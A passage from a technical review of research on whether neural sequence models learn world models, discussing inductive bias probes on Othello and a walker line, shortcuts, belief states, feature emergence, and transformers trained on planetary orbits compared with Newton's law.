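D-IB₌ = 1 − P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′), q(x) = q(x′))

D-IB≠ = 1 − P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | q(x) ≠ q(x′)).

A learner that went entirely by legal tokens would score 0 on the first and 1 on the second, after rescaling.

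| Network | Line, same tokens | Line, different tokens | Othello, same tokens | Othello, different tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.740 | 0.844 | 0.521 | 0.798 |
| LSTM | 0.873 | 0.952 | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.626 | 0.710 | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| Mamba | 0.764 | 0.933 | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.778 | 0.920 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

Every network is worse at separating states that allow the same moves than states that allow different moves, and Vafa and colleagues report that each of these gaps is statistically significant. But the networks still separate many of the states that allow the same moves, since their scores on those states are far from 0.

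The partition also explains less of the low D-IB scores than one might expect. In Othello, the overall D-IB is almost identical to the score for pairs with different legal moves (0.624 and 0.625 for the transformer), so pairs with the same legal moves must be very rare in the test, and grouping them together can hardly have affected the total. Most of the shortfall comes from boards that the network labels alike even though they allow different moves. On the line, about 40 per cent of the pairs in different states have the same legal tokens. If the networks had separated these pairs as reliably as the others, the shortfall in D-IB would have shrunk by about half for Mamba but only a tenth for the transformer.

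The gap on the line could also arise because positions 2, 3 and 4 are next to one another, while the pairs with different legal tokens include 1 and 5, at opposite ends. A network that tracked position but was sometimes off by one would also confuse the middle positions more often than the rest. Comparing positions 1 and 2 with positions 2 and 3 would distinguish the two explanations, because the positions in each pair are one step apart but only 2 and 3 have the same legal tokens.

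This kind of grouping doesn't rule out a detailed map either. In the taxi model that Beckmann and colleagues examined, intersections with the same exits had similar directions in the model's activations, but the activations still differed enough to distinguish nearly all of them.

### What fine-tuning can miss

The probe measures how a network learns a new task, but next-move training doesn't reward a network for being easy to retrain. Vafa and colleagues test learning because people use large pretrained models as a starting point for new tasks. A poor score matters to those users whatever its cause, because a network's record of the board is of little use to them if fine-tuning doesn't draw on it.

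Fine-tuning might even damage such a record. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, tested this on a transformer trained to predict planetary orbits, a case where Vafa and colleagues had found a poor inductive bias. With the network frozen, a linear readout of its activations correlated at 0.91 with the true gravitational force on unfamiliar test data. The correlation was 0.05 when they fine-tuned the whole network to predict the force, and 0.65 when they fine-tuned only the last layer. After fine-tuning, the planet's speed and its distance from the star were harder to read from the network's activations, but the mass was not.

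This shows that a fine-tuned network can fail at a task even though the frozen network contained most of what the task requires, but fine-tuning may not always do such damage. The fine-tuning data, which followed the design of Vafa and colleagues, contained stars of only one mass. Internò and colleagues trained their readout on examples drawn from the wide range of masses in the network's original training data, so the readout also had more varied data.

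Fine-tuning can also overstate what a network had already learned. Internò and colleagues tested networks that had learned to simulate supernova explosions, but only poorly. The readout from the frozen networks missed the true internal energy by about 140 per cent on average, but fine-tuning a whole network reduced the error to 18 per cent because it taught the network something new. Vafa and colleagues' untrained networks help guard against this mistake by showing how much fine-tuning can teach by itself.

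For a single-task model, then, failing the probe is weak evidence that the state is missing. Othello-GPT's activations encode the board in a form that a linear probe can read almost perfectly and later layers use. But Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned different networks, which may have encoded the board less accurately. Internò and colleagues did not test the line or Othello, so it is also unclear whether fine-tuning on 100 random labels does any damage there.

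Researchers could help settle this with a variant of the probe that keeps the trained network frozen, fits only a small readout to the same random labels, and calculates R-IB and D-IB as before. If R-IB rose well above the scores in the tables, that would mean the networks had represented the state and fine-tuning had failed to use it. If R-IB stayed low for the line, where five positions should be easy to label, the transformer probably records the position poorly or in a form that a simple readout can't use.

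## How much of a domain does training on one task require a model to learn?

If a transformer trained on the walker's line records the position poorly, its task may not have required anything better. How much of the state a predictor must distinguish depends on how far ahead it predicts and whether it has access to earlier tokens. In practice, networks pick up information their task does not require and fail to learn rules that would let them handle cases they have not seen.

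### Looking one or two tokens ahead

| Position | Legal next tokens | "L, L" | "R, R" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay, R | illegal | legal |
| 2 | L, stay, R | illegal | legal |
| 3 | L, stay, R | legal | legal |
| 4 | L, stay, R | legal | illegal |
| 5 | L, stay | legal | illegal |

To predict one token, a perfect predictor only needs to distinguish three groups: position 1, position 5, and the three positions in the middle. To predict which two-token continuations are legal, it must distinguish all five positions, because "L, L" is illegal from 2, "R, R" is illegal from 4, and both are legal from 3. On a line with n positions, a predictor looking k tokens ahead must distinguish the k positions nearest each wall, but can treat the other n − 2k as one group. With 101 positions, it needs to distinguish them all only if it looks at least 50 tokens ahead.

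The three groups are enough to predict one token, but not a series of tokens. If a network stores only that the walker is in the middle group and the next token is L, the walker may now be at position 1, where L is illegal, or still in the middle. A recurrent network has only its running summary and the newest token, so it must track which of the five positions the walker is at, even though it predicts only one token at a time. A transformer can reread the whole sequence at every step, recount the R's and L's, and keep only the group in its final activations.

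According to a theorem in *The Belief State Transformer* (2024), a next-token predictor can be perfect even if its final activations omit information about the past that would help predict later tokens. A second theorem extends this to models that predict a fixed number of tokens ahead. The walker is an example of this too, because positions 3, 4 and 5 on a line of seven give the same probabilities for the next two tokens. The theorems show only that such models can exist, not that training produces them. They also apply only to the final activations, whereas the most accurate probes of Othello-GPT read an earlier layer.

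### Shortcuts to the state

Even a network that has to output the state need not compute the transitions one by one. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) call a solution a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than the length of the sequence. They focus on shortcuts with reasonably narrow layers, because a wide enough network could memorise every sequence.

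Their most general shortcut treats each token as a function that maps every state to the next one. In their version of the line, a move into a wall is legal but leaves the walker in place. R therefore sends positions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5. The pair "R, R" sends them to 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5, and the pair "L, L" sends them to 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3. Combining the two pairs gives the effect of all four tokens, which send the positions to 1, 2, 3, 3 and 3. Each round of combining doubles the number of tokens that each function covers, so 100 tokens take seven rounds. The network doesn't need to look up where the walker started until those rounds are done.

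Liu and colleagues prove that this works for every finite automaton, but their construction needs vectors whose size grows in proportion to the number of states. For Othello, the vectors would need about as many entries as there are possible boards, so Othello-GPT must use some other method to track a 60-move game with eight layers.

Some automata have even shorter shortcuts. One layer can track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of 1s by adding them up. Two layers are enough for the line with walls, because the network can find the walker's latest visit to a wall, which makes everything earlier irrelevant, and add up the moves since then. On the original line, where illegal moves never occur, the network only has to count R's and L's.

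To see whether training finds shortcuts, Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on random 100-token sequences from 19 automata. They trained the networks to predict the states directly, which is easier than inferring them from next tokens. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs was more than 99 per cent accurate on new sequences. Some attention heads in the network trained on the line picked out the walker's latest visit to a wall. In a variant closer to next-token prediction, a network learned to report only whether the walker on a nine-position line was at a wall, and its accuracy rounded to 100 per cent.

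These solutions were fragile. The transformers that tracked whether the number of 1s was odd or even were trained on sequences in which about half the tokens were 1s. They became less accurate when 1s were much rarer or more common, and when sequences were longer than in training. LSTMs, which are recurrent, stayed perfectly accurate in both tests. The transformers probably lost accuracy because they relied on the total number of 1s, which has many possible values, some of them rare in training, whereas the state is either odd or even, and both are common. A shortcut can therefore give the right state on nearly all familiar sequences while depending on a different quantity.

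### Beliefs about a hidden state

On the walker's line and in Othello, the tokens so far determine the state. If chance hides the state, the most a predictor can have is a probability for each possible state. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, study this set of probabilities, called a belief state. (The residual stream is the vector at each position that a transformer's layers update.)

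In their simplest example, a source emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats this cycle forever. It has three hidden states, one for each step of the cycle. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point gives each state a probability of 1/3, then updates these probabilities after each token x:

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here η is the row of current probabilities, and each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of emitting x and moving from one state to another. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. For example, if the token is a 1, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random bit, so the observer assigns probability 2/3 to a random bit coming next and 1/3 to the fixed 0.

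| Tokens seen | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is the random bit | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The three belief states in the table, like the middle positions on the line, give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the token after that.

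Shai and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on two harder sources. One has three hidden states and many possible belief states, which form a fractal when plotted. A linear map recovered this pattern from the final activations. The other source emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. A linear map recovered all 36 from the activations of all the layers together, but not from any single layer. The distances between the recovered points closely matched the distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but matched the differences in next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31).

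The transformer therefore kept distinctions that it did not need for its next prediction, although it had lost many of them by the last layer. Shai and colleagues explain that a distinction with no effect on the next token may affect a later one, so a network that discards it will make worse predictions later. An earlier theorem makes this argument rigorous for recurrent networks, but it is only a conjecture for transformers, which can recompute a discarded distinction from the earlier tokens. Another researcher built a transformer by hand that predicts the three-bit source perfectly without representing its belief states linearly, so the task alone does not require the representation that training produced.

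The experiments used sources with only three to five hidden states and did not include edits to test whether the networks use their belief states. In Othello the belief state is the board, so the theory fits the finding that Othello-GPT represents the board. But the theory's geometry gives every possible board its own dimension, which would take far more than 512 numbers. The theory doesn't yet predict what a network keeps when it has to compress.

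### Agents with longer goals

Acting can also require knowledge of a world. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that chooses actions to reach a given goal. The world has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and an action may have several possible results. A goal is a list of up to n subgoals to reach in order, or a choice between several such lists. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

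They prove that anyone who can observe the agent's choices can estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for goals with 11 subgoals, 0.11 for 51 and 0.02 for 1,001. In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals. For example, it might have to repeat an action 100 times and aim for either at most 30 successes or more than 30. A competent agent picks the more likely option, so varying the cutoff until its choice changes shows roughly how often the action succeeds.

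Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this method on agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which made the guarantee useless, but the method still recovered the transitions with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to reach longer goals.

The result is different for an agent whose goals depend only on the outcome of its next action. Even if the agent achieves these goals perfectly, its choices don't let us bound any of the transition probabilities. At most, we could infer which of two actions is more likely to work. This resembles the walker example, where looking only one token ahead leaves most of the state undetermined, but the theorem concerns transitions rather than states.

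The theorem does not imply that the single-task models in this field must contain world models. Othello-GPT receives no goals. A taxi model receives a single goal, its destination, and the theorem gives no useful bound for n = 1. The theorem shows that an agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct the transitions, but not that the agent uses such a model to plan. It also covers only fully visible worlds. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), addresses agents that see only part of their world.

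### Features that the next token does not need

Othello-GPT represents many discs that have no effect on which moves are legal next. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, looked for the part of the training signal that produces them. Training adjusts a network's parameters along the gradient of its prediction error. For the activations at any one position in a sequence, they split this gradient into three parts that add up to the whole:

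- Direct pressure comes from the prediction of the very next token, which these activations help to make.
- Preparation, which they call pre-caching, comes from later predictions that use attention to look back at these activations.
- Circuit sharing comes from predictions that do not use these activations at all. It affects them because a transformer applies the same parameters at every position, so a computation that is useful at move 20 also runs at move 10.

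Blocking the training signal that passes from later predictions back to earlier positions removes preparation, and giving early and late positions separate parameters limits sharing. Both methods were tested on a small artificial task. Each sequence starts with ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three, followed by ten drawn from the most common token or tokens in the first half. During the first half, knowing which token is most common so far doesn't help predict the next one. Networks with neither preparation nor sharing represented the most common token poorly at this stage, and restoring either one improved the representation.

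In a harder version, the second half contains the tokens that most often followed an "A". Networks without preparation could not learn this task at all. An early layer has to record at each position whether the previous token was "A", and this record becomes useful only when a later layer reads it.

Rofin and colleagues estimated how much each part of the gradient contributed to an Othello model's representation of the board in an ordinary training run. They trained a six-layer transformer on about 5 million random games and fitted linear probes to it. They then repeated the run exactly and calculated at each step how far each part of the gradient moved the probes' readings towards their final values. A disc counts as useful if changing its owner would change the set of legal moves, and as useless otherwise. The table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals for the total contributions. Positive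 numbers mark the parts that helped to form the representation.

| Part of the gradient | Useful discs | Useless discs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct pressure | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Preparation | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

As expected, direct pressure has no clear effect on useless discs, but the network still learns to represent them, mostly through circuit sharing. This makes sense because a disc that is useless now may be useful a few moves later, and the network must compute much of the board to determine which discs matter. Probes were more accurate on useful discs than on useless ones at every layer, and the gap grew in later layers.

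Rofin and colleagues think this explains why Vafa and colleagues' fine-tuned networks were worse at separating boards with the same legal moves. Their explanation is plausible, but they measured how well the network represents single discs, not how it groups whole boards. Their test for usefulness is also too narrow. If two different lines both make H3 legal, changing one disc on either line leaves H3 legal, so the test can count the discs on both lines as useless, even though a network that ignored both lines would miss the move. The estimates cover 16 central squares and every fourth move, and they come from one network, so it is unclear how much they would vary between training runs.

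Preparation may matter more in other domains. When Rofin and colleagues trained small language models on children's stories, blocking preparation raised average prediction error (cross-entropy loss) from 2.53 to 3.29.

### Predicting the next activations

Next-latent prediction, the objective that gave the taxi models their best compression score, trains a second network to predict the transformer's final-layer activations at the next token. Teoh and colleagues prove that if these predictions and the next-token predictions are both perfect, the final-layer activations must contain all the information from past tokens that helps predict future ones.

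In the walker example, predicting the next token requires distinguishing only three groups of positions, but predicting the transformer's next activations requires distinguishing every position. Suppose the final activations are the same at positions 2, 3 and 4, and the next token is L. A walker who was at 2 is now at 1, which needs different activations because L is not legal there. A walker who was at 3 or 4 is still in the middle. The second network receives the same input in all three cases, so it can't always predict the next activations correctly unless the activations at position 2 differ from those at 3 and 4. The same argument with the token R shows that position 4 also needs its own activations. On a longer line, the argument repeats from the walls inwards until every position is distinct.

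Real training only approximates this, but it made the taxi model's activations more compact. By a standard measure, they spread over about 53 dimensions, compared with 160 after ordinary training. Predicting several tokens separately also reduced the number, to 58, but did not improve compression, so compact activations do not guarantee that a model treats different routes to the same corner alike.

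Next-latent prediction also helps with some tasks that require planning. In one, the network receives the connections of a star-shaped graph and must write out the path from the centre to a given end point. Choosing the right arm at the start is difficult, but each later step follows from the list of connections. Next-token training therefore rewards the network for learning the easy steps and does little to teach it the first choice. Networks trained on next tokens alone did badly, but those trained with next-latent prediction solved nearly every graph.

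In another task, the network must combine given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. The network solved 33.1 per cent of problems with ordinary training and 54.8 per cent when trained with next-latent prediction one step ahead. With an eight-step horizon, it solved 58.7 per cent with next-latent prediction and 57.3 per cent when trained to predict several tokens. Predicting tokens further ahead can thus bring much the same benefit on this task, but it requires a longer horizon.

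### Hiding the state during training

In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) found that networks learned the rules of artificial worlds better when training did not show them every state. These worlds consist of numbered states and a few actions. In one of them, the action L moves between states in a random but fixed pattern, and R always undoes L. A network that sees L lead from state 2 to state 1 can work out that R leads from 1 to 2, if it has learned that the actions are inverses. They withheld 5 per cent of the transitions, all of which followed from the rule and the transitions shown in training.

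They trained networks in two ways on the same paths of two actions. In both, the network has to predict the state after each action. In next-state training, it receives the starting state, the first action, the state in between and the second action. In compositional training, it receives the starting state and the two actions, but not the state in between.

| Training | States in the world | Training steps | Seen transitions | Withheld transitions |
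|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-state, small network | 1,024 | 150,000 | 100% | 0.4% |
| Next-state, large network | 8,192 | 150,000 | 100% | 0.1% |
| Next-state, large network | 8,192 | 300,000 | 100% | 0.1% |
| Compositional, large network | 8,192 | 150,000 | 100% | 97.0% |

Neither kind of training requires the network to learn the rule. It could store the seen transitions in a table, look up one action after the other, and make no errors in training while giving arbitrary answers for the withheld transitions. The difference must therefore come from inductive bias. Next-state training lets the network memorise each pair of state and action separately, whereas in compositional training it has to represent the intermediate state itself and apply the second action to that representation, which probably favours representing states and actions consistently. The networks also took much longer to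 learn the rule than the examples. In the smaller world, compositional training reached 100 per cent accuracy on seen transitions after 1,200 steps, but took 16,000 steps to reach 50 per cent on withheld ones.

This result may be compatible with the success of next-latent prediction, which also trains a network to predict what comes next, because the taxi models and Othello-GPT never receive the state after each move and have to construct it themselves. In this respect, they resemble the compositional networks, which may help explain why they learn as much as they do. Detkov and Thomson did not test networks that predict legal moves instead of states, so this explanation is a guess.

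Compositional training also has limits. In a world where the order of two actions makes no difference, some withheld transitions can be inferred directly from those seen in training, while others can be inferred only from transitions that were also withheld. Networks trained on two-action paths got 95 per cent of the direct cases right, but only 49 per cent of those that needed one more step of inference, 15 per cent with two more and 5 per cent with three more. Training on four-action paths raised accuracy on the cases with one extra step from 49 to 95 per cent, but accuracy on the cases that needed the most steps levelled off at about 20 per cent.

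The networks failed to generalize one kind of rule. In some worlds, repeating an action three, four or five times always leads back to the starting state. Transformers trained compositionally learned every transition they saw but did no better than chance on withheld ones, even when the training paths were long enough to contain the whole loop. A network may therefore apply one rule of its world to nearly every new case and still have learned nothing about another rule.

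## Do models that predict planetary orbits learn Newton's laws?

Detkov and Thomson's networks could learn every transition they saw without learning the rule behind it. Similarly, Johannes Kepler made accurate predictions possible in the early seventeenth century by finding that planets move in ellipses, but he didn't know the law of force that explains them. Isaac Newton later found that law, which also applies to many things besides planets. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits has also learned Newton's law. They concluded that it has not, but a 2026 reply attributes the failure to how the model receives positions and how many earlier positions it can use.

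### Continuing an ellipse and computing a force

Suppose a star stays at the origin and rᵢ is a planet's position at step i. If the time Δt between steps is short, Newton's laws give the next position approximately as

rᵢ₊₁ ≈ 2rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁ − Δt² · GM · rᵢ / |rᵢ|³,

where M is the star's mass and G is the gravitational constant. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The last term is the star's pull, which bends the path. A predictor that works this way needs only the two latest positions and the value of GM.

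Kepler's method uses many past positions to work out the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse, then moves the planet further along it without calculating a force. Both methods work because Newton's law implies that a lone planet around a fixed star follows an exact ellipse. If a passing body disturbed the planet, the methods would give different answers, because the old ellipse would no longer fit but the force rule would still hold once the new pull was added. If the data contain no disturbed orbits, accurate forecasts can't show which method a model uses.

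The force on a planet of mass m is GmM/r², and its acceleration is that force divided by m, so m cancels. An orbit therefore reveals the star's mass but almost nothing about the planet's, which matters for some of the tests below.

### Ten million solar systems

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets and a star of 0.5 to 5 solar masses. They left out the planets' gravitational pull on one another. Each training sequence lists 1,000 positions of the planets and the star, at intervals of either a week or six months. A token at the start indicates the interval.

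To turn positions into tokens, they cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins between −50 and 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun). Each bin is about 0.014 AU, or about 2 million kilometres, wide. They also tried continuous coordinates, which worked less well. The final model is a transformer with 109 million parameters.

On new solar systems, the transformer's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. This is less impressive than it sounds, because planets move little between most observations. Judging by the paper's error figures, repeating the last position would explain about 99.8 per cent of the variation around each orbit's average. The comparison of errors is more convincing. The transformer's mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller after 100 steps, though the second figure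 is much less certain.

### Similar states and similar predictions

For Othello and the walker, the inductive bias probe tests whether a fine-tuned model gives the same label to two sequences that share a state. A solar system's state consists of the masses, the relative position and the relative velocity. These quantities are continuous, so two solar systems almost never share a state exactly. The continuous version of the probe therefore tests whether the model makes similar predictions for similar states.

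As before, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of the model, each on its own dataset of 100 labelled examples. This time, the label in each dataset was a different linear function of the six numbers that make up the state. For two inputs x and x′, the score is

I(x, x′) = −E_D[(m_D(x) − m_D(x′))²],

where m_D is the copy fine-tuned on dataset D and E_D is the average over datasets. For example, if three copies predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 for one input and 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9 for another, the squared differences are 0.01, 0.01 and 0, and the score is about −0.007. A score near zero means that the copies treat the two inputs alike. (The general definition first allows a simple function to convert one prediction into the other, but the orbit test does not use this.)

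Even a perfect learner would give different predictions for different states, so the researchers compared the transformer's score with that of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state and learns from the same labels. They grouped pairs of inputs by the oracle's score and plotted the transformer's average score for each group. If the transformer extrapolated from the state as the oracle does, the points would lie on a 45-degree line.

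The transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. The comparison was somewhat unfair, because the oracle received the planet's mass, which the transformer could hardly infer from the orbit. However, Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses. Both bodies move visibly around their common centre, so their positions reveal both masses. In that experiment, they also made the task easier by labelling two points on each trajectory and asking only about the rest of it, but the transformer still did poorly.

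### Looking for a formula in the predictions

Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the original transformer to predict a more familiar function of the state, the force vector on each of the eight planets of our solar system. They gave it the true forces for 1 per cent of the observations, at most ten per planet. The predicted vectors were poor and often pointed in the wrong direction.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict only the strength of the force, using 9,000 simulated systems and two labelled points from each of another 1,000. They tested it on other points from those 1,000 systems, choosing those with states most similar to labelled states. The masses are constant within a system, so the force there should vary only with distance.

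To see what law the predictions followed, the researchers used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The search combined the two masses and the distance r using addition, multiplication, sines, cosines, exponentials and inverses, and balanced accuracy against length. These operations are enough to write Newton's law, F ∝ m₁m₂/r², as a short formula. The researchers ran the search on five samples of 1,000 predictions each, and called each sample a galaxy.

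| Sample | Formula found for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

None of these formulas resembles Newton's law, and three don't include the distance. The same search recovered the correct law in all five samples when it was run on an oracle's predictions. The transformer trained on pairs of comparable bodies did no better than the original one. Its predictions gave a force proportional to m₁/exp(r).

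The five formulas probably differ because no short formula describes the transformer's predictions. If the network followed any simple rule, the search should have found roughly the same rule each time. When nothing fits well, the search still returns its best candidate. Vafa and colleagues say that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but that goes further than the evidence, because all five samples are random draws from one fine-tuned network's predictions on one set of test systems.

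In the force tests, the oracle averages the forces from the two labelled examples with the most similar true states. It contains no law of gravity, but its predictions obey Newton's law because they are averages of correct forces from nearby states. This result shows that the labels and the formula search were good enough to recover the law. It also shows that the transformer only needed to give similar answers for similar states to succeed.

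The failure could still come from fine-tuning rather than from missing information in the original network, as in the orbit experiment by Internò and colleagues.

### Bins with no order

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the transformer was at a disadvantage from the start. The vectors for the 7,000 bins, called embeddings, start out random, like those for the squares in Othello-GPT, so the network has to learn the order of the bins from the data.

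A linear map from the released model's embeddings to the true coordinates had an R² of about 0.86. The model had learned the rough order of the bins but not the fine detail. A circular orbit plotted using the positions recovered from the embeddings broke up into four fuzzy clouds.

To find out what affects the order, they trained small transformers on sine waves cut into bins. With V bins and D training tokens, the quality of the map followed

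1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · D^(−1.15) · V^(1.33).

Doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map. Using fewer bins helped most, but very wide bins make the predicted positions imprecise. Lengthening the embedding vectors beyond about eight numbers hardly helped.

Liu and colleagues overstate the problem when they call the poor map a "deal breaker" on the grounds that a network can't compute 1/r² without an accurate distance. The embeddings are only the first step in the computation, and the released model predicts positions very accurately, so its later layers probably recover much of the missing order. But the poor map could still matter when the model is fine-tuned on a few labels. If the network represents neighbouring positions as unrelated, a force learned at one position may not carry over to the next.

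Continuous coordinates avoid the problem, but small errors build up when the model feeds its own predictions back in, and the planet may fall into the sun or fly away. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training while keeping the target exact, so the model learns to make good predictions from slightly wrong histories. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave more accurate orbits than the best choice of bins at every training set size they tried. Without noise, continuous coordinates could do worse than bins when there was a lot of data, which may explain why Vafa and colleagues had preferred bins.

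### Two steps of history or a hundred

Even with continuous coordinates, the network did not represent force accurately, so Liu and colleagues changed how many past positions it could use. They then trained linear probes on its activations to read two sets of quantities. One set describes the ellipse by its two semi-axes and a vector that gives its orientation and elongation. The other is the strength of the force and its two components. The table gives the probes' approximate R².

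| Positions the network can use | Ellipse | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.9 |

Between these extremes, as the context grew longer, the ellipse could gradually be read from the model more accurately and the force less accurately. Liu and colleagues conclude that a transformer learns a Newtonian world model with a short context and a Keplerian one with a long context.

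However, the Keplerian networks predicted orbits better. Fitting a curve to many points averages out noise, whereas an error in either position directly affects a calculation based on only two. Training for accurate prediction therefore does not favor the force method when a network has a long history. The researchers limited the context to two positions because they knew that Newton's equation needs only two. This builds in less physics than a formula would, but it still relies on knowing something about the answer.

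In their reply, Liu and colleagues probed frozen networks. They didn't repeat the test that the original model failed, which involved fine-tuning a network to predict force from a few labels, so we don't know whether the two-position network would pass the inductive bias probe.

Their orbits are also simpler because they set GM to 1 for every star. The acceleration is therefore −r/|r|³, which depends only on the planet's position, and the network receives that position as input. A probe may be able to read the acceleration from a layer that computes many nonlinear functions of position, even if the network did not learn to compute force. Probing an untrained copy of the network would show how much of the probe's score can be achieved without training.

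There is a further problem with the two components of the force. Rearranging the first formula in this section gives

−Δt² · GM · rᵢ / |rᵢ|³ ≈ rᵢ₊₁ − 2rᵢ + rᵢ₋₁.

The right-hand side is a linear combination of the two input positions and the position the network must output. A linear probe could therefore get a good estimate of the force's components from any accurate two-position predictor, whatever method it uses. By the standard of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, such a representation would hardly count as emergent. The approximation is rough for the smallest orbits, which take only about 11 steps to complete. It also doesn't directly give the strength of the force, so the result for strength is better evidence.

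A context of two positions could not work with the original data, because the stars vary tenfold in mass and the same two positions can lead to different next positions. A third position would be enough to calculate the star's pull if the measurements were exact, but positions are rounded to bins that are too wide. Over one week, the pull term in the formula is about one bin for the Earth and about 4 per cent of a bin for Jupiter. With six-month intervals, the Earth moves halfway around its orbit in one step, so the short-step formula no longer applies. A model trained on these data has to combine many positions, even if it then uses them to compute a force.

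It is also debatable whether the Keplerian network lacks a world model. If GM is known, the ellipse and the planet's place on it determine the planet's position and velocity. They therefore describe the same state, and they give the right transitions as long as nothing disturbs the orbit. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a model based on force would cope with radically new situations, but they don't test this. One could test it by suddenly changing a planet's speed halfway through a sequence and measuring how soon the predictions follow the new orbit. A network that relied on the whole history should need many steps to adjust, while one that used only the latest positions should adjust almost at once.

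### Building in the physics

Neural networks had helped recover Newton's law before. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) trained a graph network on 30 years of NASA data for 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons). The network computes an interaction for every pair of bodies from the displacement between them.

The design includes much of Newton's mechanics. For each pair of bodies, the two interactions are equal and opposite, as Newton's third law requires. The network adds up the interactions on each body and divides the sum by a number it learns for that body. This number plays the role of mass, since Newton's second law says that acceleration is force divided by mass. The network was trained to predict the observed acceleration, not the next position.

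The researchers then applied symbolic regression to the part of the network that computes the interactions, and it found F = −G·M₁M₂·r/|r|³. The learned masses were off by 9.1 per cent on average. When the researchers replaced the neural network with the formula and refitted the masses, the error fell to 1.6 per cent. The formula also predicted orbits more accurately than the network had. The masses of bodies that barely affect others remained hard to estimate, much like the planets' masses in the transformer's data.

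Lemos and colleagues say this was possible only because of the assumptions they built in. Their network had to learn how force depends on mass and distance, but not that forces exist, that they act between pairs of bodies, or how they produce motion. The result shows that a formula search can recover the law from a network when one component is already designed to compute force, so it doesn't contradict the transformer's failure.

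### Adding a little structure

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, took an intermediate approach. They kept next-token prediction and 7,000 bins, and trained transformers of about the original size on 100,000 systems, each with one planet and one star of varied mass. Some versions predict changes in the planet's position relative to its star. Some are also trained to predict how their own activations for a body will change by the next step, given how far the body moves. Another version learns to output the planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit.

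They then fine-tuned each network on 25 force labels per orbit for the eight planets of our solar system, at two time intervals. The table gives the average cosine between the predicted and true force directions, where 1 means exactly right and 0 means perpendicular. For the last two columns, they changed the orbits without training the networks further.

| Original training | Normal orbits | More elongated orbits | Star twice as heavy |
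|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Next token and angular momentum | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Relative positions | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Relative positions and activation changes | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

These scores are low for an easy task, because the force always points from the planet to the star, so its direction depends only on their positions. A cosine of 0.34 corresponds to an error of about 70 degrees. The best version did considerably better, but it comes from a single training run, and its advantage was not consistent for the full force vector, which includes strength as well as direction.

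The force test also used much heavier stars than the original training data. Stars in training had at most about 1 per cent of the Sun's mass, while those in the test had one or two solar masses. At the same distance, a planet orbits the heavier stars at least ten times as fast, so some of the failure may be due to unfamiliar speeds.

The angular-momentum version forecast orbits better than the ordinary version, but this did not make force easier to learn. Over five training runs, it reduced the average squared error in predicted positions from 0.86 to 0.14 AU², and it beat the ordinary version every time. After fine-tuning on force, the two versions had almost the same average cosine, 0.29.

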